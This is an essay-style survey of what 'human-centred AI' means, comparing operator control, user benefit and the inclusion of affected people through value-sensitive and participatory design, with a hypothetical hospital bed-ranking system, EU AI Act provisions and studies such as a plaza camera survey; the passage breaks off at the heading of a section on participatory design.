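# Human-centred AI as the inclusion of affected people: participatory and value-sensitive design

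## Three meanings of human-centred AI

Human-centred AI (HCAI) is a label for artificial intelligence designed around people. The label comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Academics, university institutes, technology companies and legislators have all adopted it, and they mean at least three things by it. Some mean that the person who runs a system stays in control and can understand, direct, correct and stop it. Some mean that people benefit, because the system is easy to use or makes its users better at what they do. Others mean that everyone whose life the system changes, user or not, has their values considered or takes part in decisions about it.

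These meanings lead designers to do different work. Designers who want to keep the operator in control build override buttons, status displays and activity logs, while those who want to include affected people must first find them, preferably before anyone has decided what the system is for. Two older design traditions take this second approach. Value-sensitive design, a method from the 1990s, identifies the people a technology affects and builds their values into it. Participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, gives those people a share in the decisions. The founders of these traditions were not thinking of AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. It is an open question whether including people makes such systems safer or only settles whose values they serve.

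### How the phrase became ambiguous

The term "human-centred AI" is fairly new, but the complaint behind it dates back to the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers built machines mainly for experts and often neglected everybody else. Human-centred design arose in response. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, presents human-centred AI as the same response to a newer technology.

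The meaning of "human" also changed over those decades. Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues (2026) recount in *What is (H)CI* that early researchers treated the human as a user who processes information on a screen. Later researchers, including those in value-sensitive design, wanted to understand people's concerns and values. Participatory design treats the human as a stakeholder who designs alongside the technologists. The earlier ideas remained in use as newer ones arrived, so an author who writes "human-centred" today may mean any of them.

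In *What is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?*, Capel and Brereton (2023) reviewed the peer-reviewed papers that explicitly used the term or a variant such as "human-centered machine learning". They reported "considerable ambiguity" about what it means to frame, design and evaluate such AI. Their map of the research has several established clusters and two areas that were then emerging, interaction with AI and ethical AI. Because they searched for the label, the map leaves out designers who include affected people but don't call the result human-centred AI.

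Capel and Brereton offered a new definition, but two years later Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, still found no consensus and listed 26 attributes with input from practitioners. The list includes fairness and transparency as ethical foundations, along with usability and emotional intelligence. With a list this long, a company that cites usability and a campaigner who cites fairness can disagree about whether a product is human-centred, even if both describe the product correctly.

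*Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* finds that prominent writing on human-centred AI appeals to "the human" without reflecting on what the word means. It identifies several traits, of which universalism and individualism matter most here. If "the human" means everyone in general and each person singly, it is easy to overlook that one group of people may run a system while another lives with its decisions.

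### One hospital, read three ways

In a hypothetical hospital with more patients than beds, an AI system uses patients' records to estimate how urgently each patient needs a bed, then ranks them. The operator is an admissions nurse, who monitors the ranking and acts on it. The system affects the patients and also the people still waiting at home, who may never learn that it exists.

On the control reading, this system is human-centred if the nurse can see why it ranked one patient above another, move someone up the list, and switch the system off. On the benefit reading, it is human-centred if the nurse gets through the list faster and with fewer mistakes, or if patients get beds sooner. On the inclusion reading, someone must have considered what the patients and the people waiting think "urgent" should mean or, more demandingly, let them help decide.

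Actual definitions tend to combine these meanings. Xu writes that developers should build AI "for" and "with" humans, so that it amplifies, augments, enhances and empowers them and does not harm or replace them. Most of those verbs describe benefit. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, launched in 2019, similarly aims to improve the human condition through research, education, policy and practice, and to create applications that augment what people can do. It is unclear from either definition whether the patients in the hospital should have a vote.

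Another university group comes closer to inclusion. The University of Queensland's *Human-centred AI* page describes AI "in the service of humans" and commits the group to principles of participatory design, in collaboration with community members. Yet the stated purpose of those principles is to match the design to "end-user need". In the hospital the end user is the nurse, so a project could meet that purpose through workshops with nurses without involving any patients.

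Companies also write mostly about users, because their guidance is about making products for customers. Under Google's design guidebook, as quoted in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), product teams decide whether to automate a task or augment a person's ability to do it. The guidebook also describes a balance between automation and user control. Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction emphasise user understanding and control, and Apple's interface guidelines put people in control of apps. IBM's site also covers fairness and accountability, but it includes the suggestion that a system should "endear itself to the user", which Shneiderman questions.

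*Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) criticises the benefit reading. It examines how published visions of human-centred AI use the word "empowerment" and objects that designers grant this power to users after assuming that users have already given up the choice of whether to take part at all. The objection is persuasive in the hospital case. Shorter waits would be a real gain for patients, but somebody else would have chosen it for them, and they might lose something they cared about more, such as being near their family.

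### The operator in control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has worked out the control reading most fully. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he traces it to his public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab in early 1997. Maes wanted software agents that would take initiative because they knew their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that people could understand and direct.

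His framework starts from an objection to the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. On this scale, each increase in automation reduces human control. The US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted the same trade-off in its six levels for self-driving cars.

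Shneiderman's 2020 paper replaces the single line with two axes, the degree of computer automation and the degree of human control, so a design can score high on both, as a phone camera does. The camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, decides when to take it, and can touch the screen to move the focus from a nearby bush to the person behind it.

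The goal is often high human control and high automation, though Shneiderman makes exceptions. An airbag needs high automation and low control because nobody has time to approve its deployment. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano call for high control and low automation because people want the mastery for its own sake. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both.

Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch it off. Excessive human control also kills people, so even Shneiderman, the best-known advocate of operator control, wants machines to overrule operators sometimes. He approves of ignition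 locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol, and of the interlock that stops a pilot from engaging reverse thrust before the aircraft is on the ground.

One of his worked examples happens to come from a hospital. After surgery, some patients receive pain relief from a pump, and Shneiderman describes four designs for it:

- A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times, with little automation and little control.
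- A more automated pump picks the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, although the sensors cannot tell how much pain the patient feels.
- A pump with a trigger lets the patient ask for a dose, with a lockout of typically six to ten minutes and a limit on the total over one to four hours.
- The pump he prefers keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, explains the limits to the patient, and reports to a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

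Shneiderman calls designs that succeed in this way "supertools". He chose the word over "teammate", "partner" and "collaborator", which he thinks lead designers to imitate people when they should be helping them. His examples include surgical devices, the control rooms for NASA's Mars rovers and the Bloomberg terminals that financial traders use. A supertool may contain a great deal of AI, but it is still a tool because someone can predict what it will do and remains responsible for the result. To support this, his interface rules require designers to show the objects and actions of interest continuously, make actions quick and reversible, give feedback on each one, and report progress and completion. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022), his summary of his book on the subject, promises devices that amplify human abilities while "ensuring human control". In his view,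 people do better work because they stay in charge.

The framework rests on a set of well-chosen examples. The 2020 paper reports no experiment comparing designs from different parts of the chart, and Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. The framework is therefore useful for sorting designs, but much weaker as evidence that high control and high automation can be combined in a task nobody has yet designed for.

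It also matters whether the person operating a system is the person it affects. Patients operate the pain pump themselves, so giving the operator control gives the patient a say. The operator is also the person affected in the case of the camera, the elevator and the dishwasher. But in the admissions system, a nurse operates a system that affects patients, and neither of Shneiderman's axes measures how much influence those patients had.

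He does give stakeholders a place in the design process. The 2020 paper lists design strategies "to build confidence across stakeholder communities" among the technical practices that make a system reliable, along with audit trails, benchmark tests and checks for biased data. This kind of engagement aims at acceptance, and a hospital could achieve it by explaining a finished system well. He looks to regulators, professional bodies, certifiers, auditors and insurers for outside oversight. The essay goes somewhat further, calling for explanations that let people seek redress for decisions they find unfair and imagining care recipients rating their caregivers. These measures would give affected people real power, but only after the system has acted.

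Other authors who start from human control disagree with Shneiderman more about the machine's role than about the human's. Xu accepts that an AI system may be a collaborator as well as a tool, provided that people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, expects people to live among so many automated processes that they will have neither the time nor the capacity to supervise each in detail. He proposes occasional intervention instead. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself can pause it while small children walk past, or take the wheel to keep it off tree roots, and the automation then resumes.

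Herrmann extends the idea to decisions about people, and his taxonomy of interventions fits the admissions nurse well. The nurse could reject a ranking, change it for one patient, or shift a threshold for the case at hand. These interventions are temporary by definition, so they affect the current patient but leave the system unchanged. Herrmann hopes that organisations will study the interventions and reconfigure the AI accordingly, so a nurse's corrections might eventually change the rule. The patients would still depend on the nurse noticing a problem. Herrmann also raises the case of an automated decision that harms people with dual citizenship, where the remedy is again a veto for a human decision-maker and the people harmed have no role.

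### The people a system affects

The Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers in North America, turned to these people in a short policy paper, *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines human-centred AI as placing humans at the centre of every phase of design and deployment. This definition starts earlier than Shneiderman's, with the choice of problem, and continues through data collection to evaluations of whether a system benefits the people it directly affects. The paper then considers two answers to the question in its title.

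Inclusion can apply to the people who build AI. Computing researchers have never been a representative sample of the population, and Mihalcea and colleagues recommend national efforts to broaden the profession. Inclusion can also apply to end users and to direct and indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders feel its effects but rarely or never use it. In the paper's example, software helps American child-welfare agencies identify risks and decide where to place a child. The caseworkers who use it are direct stakeholders, and the foster children and foster families affected by the decisions are indirect stakeholders. Mihalcea and colleagues warn that if designers leave all of these people out and also remove the caseworkers' discretion, the decisions can endanger the children and drive caseworkers to quit.

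That warning contains two separate complaints, one about operator control, because caseworkers lose their discretion, and one about inclusion, because foster children are left out. An agency could fix either problem without fixing the other. For example, it could restore the caseworkers' right to overrule the software and still not listen to the children.

The paper describes forms of inclusion that range from weaker to stronger. In the weaker forms, designers study a diverse group of applicants before launch, which Mihalcea and colleagues think would have caught the confusing navigation and unexplained insurance terms of HealthCare.gov in 2013. In the stronger forms, funders assess research proposals for community leadership as well as engagement, and the joint search for a solution may end in a decision not to use AI. Mihalcea and colleagues concede that people's values may conflict and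 that what suits one community may not scale. The paper is a brief for policymakers, so it argues from examples and does not try to measure whether participation improves systems. It does show that a definition of human-centred AI can include people who will never operate the system.

### Control without inclusion, and inclusion without control

Suppose the nurse in the hospital example has everything Shneiderman could want. The screen explains each ranking, the nurse can easily move any patient up or down the list, and a log records every change. The hospital's managers and the software vendor wrote the ranking rule, and they gave weight to a short expected stay to free up beds quickly. Patients with several chronic illnesses therefore rank lower. They would have objected, but nobody consulted them. The nurse can move individual patients up, and may do so often, but has no reason to treat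 the general pattern as an error, because the system is working as the hospital intended.

Now suppose that patients, carers and people from the waiting list met for several months and wrote the rule. It puts medical urgency first, then time waited, and makes an allowance for people who have nobody at home to look after them. The hospital adopts the rule as written and lets the system assign beds overnight with no nurse on duty. One night a laboratory changes the units it uses to report a blood test, and the system starts classifying very sick patients as healthy when neither a nurse nor the people who wrote the rule are there to stop it.

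Terms from AI safety research help to describe these cases. A system's **target** is what people intend it to do, including the values they intend it to serve. **Adherence** is whether the system reliably pursues its target, including in situations its designers did not test. **Alignment**, which involves both, means making an AI system act as people intend or in line with values they have chosen. The patients who sank down the first list had a grievance about the target. On the night of the blood tests, the system failed to adhere to a target that the patients had chosen.

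### The EU AI Act

European law treats human-centred AI as a matter of both control and inclusion, but not equally. The first article of the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) includes promoting the uptake of "human-centric" and trustworthy AI among the Act's purposes. *Human-centricity in AI governance* criticises policy documents for adopting the idea of human-centred design without rethinking it for public governance. This is risky because legislators have to consider everyone a product might hurt, not only the users its designers can usually identify.

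The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law, has postponed the articles that would give the word practical meaning. Under the original timetable, every rule was to apply by 2 August 2027.

| Provision | Whom it concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1, purpose | People in general | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Those who oversee a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
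| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Groups whom the system is likely to affect | 2 December 2027, since it covers only Annex III uses |

Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so the admissions system would probably count as high-risk if it handled emergencies. The rules apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

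*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, puts the control reading into law. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In a hospital, the staff assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those risks fall largely on patients, but the article gives the powers to staff such as nurses. The 2026 amendments left the article's wording unchanged, but they allow the Commission to limit how the article applies to certain Annex I products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

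The European Commission's *Article 27* text requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers to carry out an assessment before they first use most kinds of Annex III system. They must describe the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the authority that supervises the market. The 2026 law lets them reuse relevant parts of a data-protection assessment.

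These requirements oblige a hospital to consider affected people, but participation appears only in the explanatory text that the European Commission publishes alongside the articles. According to *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of the groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate. A hospital that completes the whole assessment without speaking to any patients will therefore have met the requirement.

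## Value-sensitive design and people who never use the system

Designers of computerised medical records have often considered the doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers who use them, but given too little thought to patients' privacy. Friedman, Kahn and Borning cite this in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as an example of design overlooking people who never use the system. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed at the University of Washington, requires designers to identify such people from the start.

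The method separates direct stakeholders, like the caseworkers in the child-welfare example, from indirect stakeholders, like the foster children. The terms describe roles, so one person can be both. An urban planner who runs a computer model of a city's growth is a direct stakeholder, and also an indirect one if the planner lives in that city. Direct stakeholders don't necessarily have power over a system, since a worker on an assembly line may use one all day and have no control over it. In the hospital example, the admissions nurse is a direct stakeholder, and the indirect stakeholders include the patients, the people waiting at home, and the relatives who look after anyone the hospital doesn't admit.

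### What counts as a value

The same paper defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, including friendship, art, clean air and morning tea. This definition lets designers record anything people care about, but it gives them no reason to put a patient's privacy ahead of a nurse's taste in screen colours. The founders therefore emphasise values with moral import, those concerning fairness, justice, welfare or virtue. They list thirteen values that computer systems often affect, among them privacy, autonomy, trust, freedom from bias and informed consent. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) includes this emphasis in its definition of values as "what is important to people in their lives ...".

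*Value-sensitive design and global digital health* proposes going further by having designers first work out which values are moral ones, meaning values that override others, and treat the rest, such as cost and user satisfaction, only as factors in a trade-off. A hospital patient may want a bed by the window and also not to lose a place in the queue for being old. Both wishes are values on the broad definition, but only the second could plausibly override the hospital's interest in filling beds quickly.

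### The three investigations

Value-sensitive design consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Designers repeat them as a project develops, and the results of each can change the others.

Designers can do much of the conceptual investigation at a desk. They list the stakeholders, write down how the system could benefit or harm each group, and match each benefit or harm to a value. Then they draw on philosophy and earlier research to write a working definition of each important value, a few sentences long. For the admissions system, they might notice that the short-stay rule harms patients with several chronic illnesses, and match that harm to fairness. Fairness needs a definition before anyone can test for it. It could mean that two patients in equal medical danger wait equally long, or that no group of patients waits much longer on average than another. The two definitions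 can conflict, because some groups arrive sicker than others.

The empirical investigation studies people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. A typical interviewer asks whether some feature of a technology is "all right or not all right", and then asks why, which often reveals more. In an example from the founders, an older person doesn't mind relatives learning from a home camera that they have a visitor, but doesn't want them to know who it is. At the hospital, researchers could ask patients and carers whether the system may take into account how long someone is likely to stay. They could also observe the nurses, because people don't always act on the values they profess. A nurse might sincerely believe that medical urgency should come first and still move up the patients whose families complain.

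In the technical investigation, designers examine the technology itself. They may study how an existing feature helps or hinders a value. For example, blurring the picture on a video link between offices protects privacy better, but colleagues then learn less about who is around. Designers may also build something new to support values they have identified. The hospital's designers could trace which items in a patient's record move the patient down the list, then limit how much the expected length of stay counts or set a maximum wait.

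Designers could also change the rules around the software. Friedman and colleagues describe a large software company whose staff worried that asking or answering questions on an internal knowledge base could hurt their reputations. Its designers considered anonymous posting together with management's policy on whether contributions would count in annual reviews. A hospital could similarly give patients the right to have a doctor review their ranking, which no change to the algorithm would provide.

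An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, shows how the investigations affect one another. Friedman and colleagues first divided informed consent into five conditions: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then examined how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had treated cookies between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved, but they still accepted every cookie by default and did not tell users what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. The team redesigned the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red. Evaluating the redesign led the team to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent may become numb to them and agree by rote.

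Not every project returns to its definitions in this way. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* warns that a strict division into three investigations may suggest that designers can define the key values before they understand local needs and practices. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, which applies the method to machine learning for deliberative decision-making in elections, puts the definitions first. An earlier paper by Auliya and colleagues analysed democracy, privacy and the relation between them, and the newer study explores what stakeholders think of the possible technology. This order does little harm as long as the stakeholders' answers can still change the definitions.

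### Whom to include and whom to leave out

The founders of value-sensitive design admit that almost anyone, including future generations, could count as an indirect stakeholder of some systems, so designers have to limit which groups they consider. They advise designers to list as many groups as possible, then give priority to groups the system affects strongly, particularly if a moral issue is involved, and to large groups it affects somewhat. Designers should check this first list against what they learn from people in the field. If a group, such as young children, cannot speak for itself in a design meeting, designers need representatives from the group or, failing that, advocates.

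The search for stakeholders can reveal people nobody had considered. The designers of a phone app for bus passengers realised that bus drivers were important indirect stakeholders. Another team, studying apps that let parents monitor teenagers, wrote short stories about how families might use them. In one, a father secretly installs tracking software on his son's phone and finds that he is also learning a lot about the son's best friend, who never agreed to this. Friedman and colleagues call such a story a value scenario. The founders' website, *About VSD*, describes stakeholder tokens, which help designers identify direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders.

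Designers must give a reason for each group they include, and Friedman and colleagues think the reasons for leaving groups out can be equally important. The hospital's team might include patients with chronic illnesses because the short-stay rule harms them most. It might leave out ambulance crews because they neither use the ranking nor need a bed. The crews could reply that they queue outside with their patients whenever the wards are full. The written reason gives them something specific to dispute, which they would not have if the team had forgotten them.

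But the method doesn't include a test of whether a reason is good enough. A team that left out all patients because they "lack technical knowledge" would still have stated a reason, though a poor one. The 2017 survey says that new methods are particularly needed for setting priorities among indirect stakeholders, and it mentions that setting some of them aside is difficult to justify.

### Value dams and flows

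Designers who include several groups will probably meet value tensions, which are conflicts between values within one person or between groups. Friedman and colleagues advise treating most tensions as limits on the range of possible designs, in the hope that some design will satisfy everyone well enough. One technique for looking for such a design is "value dams and flows". Designers first remove every option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. These objections are the dams. They then favour the remaining options that a good percentage of people find appealing, which are the flows. Projects have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7 to 10 per cent, though the founders of value-sensitive design say the right figure is still an open research question.

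Denning and colleagues used the technique to choose security measures for implanted cardiac devices, which must let doctors reach the controls in an emergency but keep attackers out. The researchers showed patients rough models of several solutions, including a bracelet with a password printed on it, a tattoo encoding the password, and a version of the tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. They then eliminated the solutions that patients found objectionable. If they had only counted supporters, they might have chosen a popular solution that a few patients could not bear to have on their bodies.

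Suppose designers at the hospital show 200 patients and carers several rules for ranking. The short-stay rule is liked by 60 per cent, but 12 per cent strongly object to it, so the designers discard it. They choose a rule based on urgency and time waited, which 45 per cent like and 3 per cent strongly oppose. Here the technique protects a minority from a popular rule. It would not protect patients with chronic illnesses if they made up only 4 per cent of the people asked, because their objections would fall below the threshold even if they all objected. The technique could also eliminate every option, since any way of rationing beds makes somebody wait.

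### A camera above a plaza

The founders' own research shows what designers may miss by asking only the users of a system. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) describe mounting a high-definition camera on a university building overlooking a plaza with a fountain. They covered the window of an office just below the camera with a 50-inch screen showing almost the same view live, to test whether a screen could give office workers some of the psychological benefits of a real window. Preliminary results in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* suggest that people looked at the screen as often as at the window, but that those who gazed for half a minute or more recovered better from mild stress if they had the window.

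The people in the office were the direct stakeholders, while those crossing the plaza, who appeared on the screen without knowing it, were indirect stakeholders. Researchers in the plaza gave 750 of these passers-by a short paper survey, which explained that a camera was showing the fountain live in someone's office and that faces were recognisable.

Most of them took the news calmly, though 53 per cent were surprised. To describe their feelings, 85 per cent chose at least one neutral description, such as "curious" or "so what?", and 28 per cent chose at least one negative description. When asked directly, 22 per cent said that the display violated their privacy. Of these, 72 per cent wanted a law against it, and 36 per cent thought that their privacy would still be violated if a big sign announced the camera.

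The survey then described seven situations in which people might watch the live picture, from an office in the same building to millions of homes around the world. Of the respondents, 45 per cent accepted every situation and 16 per cent rejected every one. The other 39 per cent accepted some and rejected others, so more than half objected to at least one. Women were more likely than men to object to each one. For example, 59 per cent of women and 37 per cent of men objected to a screen in an apartment half a mile away.

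Objections were sometimes less common when the audience was larger. Among the people whose answers varied, 80 per cent objected to an audience in the single nearby apartment, but only 66 per cent objected to one in thousands of local homes. One possible explanation, which Friedman and colleagues drew from later interviews, is that with more people watching, somebody might come to help in an emergency.

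Those interviews compared people watching the live screen with people in the plaza it showed. The researchers spoke to 120 people in four groups of 30, each with 15 men and 15 women. They interviewed one group in the plaza and another in the office with the screen. The third group sat in the same office with a real window and the fourth with a drawn curtain, and the interviewers asked both to imagine the screen. The table gives the percentage of people at the real screen and in the plaza who said each situation was "not all right".

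| Where people watch the live picture | Men at the screen | Men in the plaza | Women at the screen | Women in the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| Office without a window, same building | 0 | 13 | 27 | 29 |
| Apartment half a mile away | 0 | 21 | 53 | 47 |
| Apartment in Tokyo | 0 | 27 | 53 | 50 |
| Thousands of local homes | 7 | 27 | 47 | 50 |
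| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 7 | 27 | 40 | 57 |
| Millions of homes worldwide | 0 | 40 | 47 | 50 |

Between 0 and 7 per cent of the men at the screen objected, compared with 13 to 40 per cent of the men in the plaza. Women objected about as often in both places. Similar shares of the men said that the display violated people's privacy (23 per cent at the screen and 21 per cent in the plaza), but the men at the screen were much more willing to call it all right anyway.

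The men who only imagined the screen objected about as often as the men in the plaza. Only the men who had the real screen in front of them were more tolerant. A company that asks its customers about a product they already enjoy may therefore hear fewer worries on other people's behalf than it would have before the launch.

Each group had only 15 people, so 7 per cent represents one person. The difference between the two groups of men across all seven situations is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but 90 per cent of the interviewees were aged 18 to 25 and all were on one American campus. Friedman and colleagues accept that their questions drew attention to privacy and away from benefits such as security, so the overall level of concern they measured may be too high. This has less effect on the comparison between watchers and watched, because both groups considered the same seven situations.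 The researchers suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for instance to stalking, and keep that concern in either role, but the study did not test this explanation.

Designers would have heard almost no objections to the screen if they had interviewed only the men in the office, but many if they had interviewed only the women. Users can therefore sometimes speak up for the people a system affects, but designers can't infer from users' approval that nobody else objects. The admissions nurse may be in a similar position to the men, seeing every day how quickly the ranking fills beds but seldom meeting the people it keeps at home.

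The survey also shows how much power a value dam can give to a minority. The 16 per cent who rejected every situation are well above the usual threshold, so a team that counted them as strong objectors would have had to abandon the screen, even though only 24 per cent of respondents objected to it in an office with a window. Whether a team should have abandoned the screen would depend on how strongly people objected, which the form did not cover.

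### Who decides which values are right

Friedman and her colleagues learned what people in the plaza thought, but a survey can't show whether the 16 per cent or the 45 per cent were right. The founders recognise this limit in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, where they write that facts don't logically entail values. Critics reply that the method gives designers no way to get from facts to values.

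Manders-Huits made this case in 2011. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* draws on her work and that of Jacobs and Huldtgren to state three problems with value-sensitive design. Practitioners obscure their own voice and so claim an unfounded moral authority. They let stakeholders' values lead the design without asking whether people ought to hold those values. When values conflict, they have no ethical justification for the trade-off they choose.

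The hospital could easily run into all of these. Perhaps most people on the waiting list think that smokers should go to the back of the queue. If the designers build this into the ranking, they treat a popular opinion as a justified one. If they refuse, they rely on their own judgement, and patients may reasonably ask what gives them the authority to decide. Interviewing more patients would show more precisely how many hold this opinion, but not whether it is justified.

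The objection has persisted as designers have applied the method in new fields. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, which concerns assistive technology for older adults, finds the method poorly equipped to distinguish defensible ethical values from user preferences. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* notes that the method's founders deliberately avoid committing to one ethical theory because they consider moral discourse "rife with disagreement". That description is fair, but without such a commitment the method doesn't settle where smokers should be placed in the queue.

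In 2012, Alan Borning, one of the founders of value-sensitive design, and Michael Muller argued that the method's theory and presentation sometimes overclaimed. They wanted its practitioners to moderate their position on universal values, give the context of any list of values, and make the voices of participants and researchers clearer. The founders had held that certain values are universal, though cultures express them differently. In a book published since then, quoted in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, they give no "definitive answer" on the question.

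Their 2017 survey also advises researchers to describe their own background and perspective. Its example is a team working in Rwanda on the legacy of the genocide. The team reported that it included researchers from the United States and Canada as well as Rwandan counsellors and interpreters, and was independent of the Rwandan government. Such disclosure helps readers judge whose assumptions shaped a project, although it doesn't give the researchers any more right to decide.

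Designers can also separate their own values from those the project supports. UrbanSim simulates how a city will grow under different transport and land-use policies. Its designers leaned towards protecting the environment, while some of the people affected by planning decisions cared more about room for businesses to expand. The designers committed the project to fairness, accountability and democracy, and scheduled regular reviews to check that they were keeping to these values. They let users choose from a large set of indicators, so that each side could see how a policy affected what it cared about. They also chose the map's resolution on grounds of fairness, because a simulation needs more spatial detail to represent walking than driving.

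This largely answers the critics in the case of UrbanSim, where the designers could stay fairly neutral because officials and citizens still had to choose a policy. A hospital ranking has to put one patient above another, so its designers can't include every view of urgency and let each person pick. Even UrbanSim's designers had to choose the project's three values themselves.

Other writers want designers to take a moral position. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, compares methods partly by how much freedom they leave the designer. It reports that Manders-Huits and Zimmer recommend adding a "values advocate" to the design team, who would deliberately build in values chosen through careful ethical judgement. This would answer the complaint that designers accept whatever stakeholders value. But the review classes the proposal as one that gives designers a lot of freedom,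 so it strengthens the complaint about their authority. Giving affected people a share in the decision, as participatory design does, might avoid this, but a group of patients can also be unfair to smokers.

The critics are right that people's preferences don't by themselves justify a design, however many people are interviewed. Designers at a hospital that consults nobody also need to justify the values they choose, and they usually don't write them down. Value-sensitive design at least produces a list of the people considered, the values found and the reasons given, which a patient or a regulator can challenge.

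### When the system learns something else

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, argue that the values designers build into a machine-learning system may not stay there. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select tax returns for closer inspection. The network takes in details such as the amount owed, past suspicions of fraud and the taxpayer's address, and gives a yes or no for each return. The office wants the network to be free from bias.

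Designers using the traditional method would exclude ethnicity from the data, and then postal codes, which can act as a substitute for ethnicity. The network might still learn a bias from unrepresentative training data, or from civil servants' past decisions if it learned by imitating them. Even if the designers removed these sources too, a network that learned from its own success in finding fraud could come to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody had written. Umbrello and van de Poel call such a bias "emergent", because it arises unforeseen from the way the system learns, and "opaque", because people may not be able to detect it by inspecting the network. They say the system may "disembody" the values its designers embodied in it.

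Something similar could happen to the hospital ranking rule that the patients and carers wrote, which makes an allowance for people with nobody at home to look after them. If the system keeps learning from the nurses' corrections, and nurses tend to move a patient up after a relative phones, it may gradually learn to favour patients with attentive relatives. Nobody would have decided to change the rule, and the records of the original consultation would still describe it accurately. In the previous section's terms, the target would be the same, but the system would no longer adhere to it.

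Umbrello and van de Poel therefore extend value-sensitive design over the whole life of a system. In their process, designers analyse the context, identify values, translate these into design requirements, and test prototypes, repeating these four phases as necessary. Testing continues after launch, when designers monitor the system for unintended effects on values and redesign it if they find any. They should introduce the system in small steps, much as researchers test a new drug on increasing numbers of people. Technical measures can also help, such as training the tax office's network to select cases fairly as well as to find fraud.

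They also recommend taking some of the values from outside the project. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals are aims the system should promote as far as possible. Four principles from a European Union expert group (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) are limits it must not cross. The remaining values come from stakeholders and the local context. This partly answers the objection about authority, since a designer who refuses to penalise smokers can appeal to a principle of fairness that other people wrote, although someone still has to decide what fairness requires in a queue for beds.

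Their main illustration is Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's Robert Koch Institute introduced in April 2020 to map the spread of COVID-19. People volunteered data from their phones and smartwatches, including heart rate, sleep and postal code. Pseudonyms gave them some protection, but Umbrello and van de Poel worry about what others might do with such an app. For example, an employer could require staff to use it, so that its use would no longer be voluntary. In the Netherlands, sixty scientists and experts warned their government that a tracing app might give people a false sense of security, leading them to keep less distance and spread the disease further. Designers can address some privacy problems by changing the software, but to learn how people behave around an app they have to try it out, at least on a small scale. Under pressure from the pandemic, the institute deployed its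 app without a small trial first.

Umbrello and van de Poel applied their framework to the app after its release, and the tax office is imaginary, so neither case shows that monitoring would have caught a problem in time. Their proposal has a precedent in UrbanSim, whose designers expected new values and conflicts to emerge after release and wrote the software so they could change it quickly. Monitoring also depends on earlier decisions about stakeholders. The hospital would notice the drift towards patients with attentive relatives only if it kept comparing their waiting times with those of people who live alone. It would have little reason to do so unless someone had put people who live alone on the original list of stakeholders.

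## Participatory design and a share in decisions

Participatory design gives the people who will have to live with a technology a share in the final decisions about it, whereas value-sensitive designers may interview hundreds of people but still make those decisions themselves. Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and offices and workers feared that they would lose their jobs or be left with less skilled work.

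### Researchers who worked for the union

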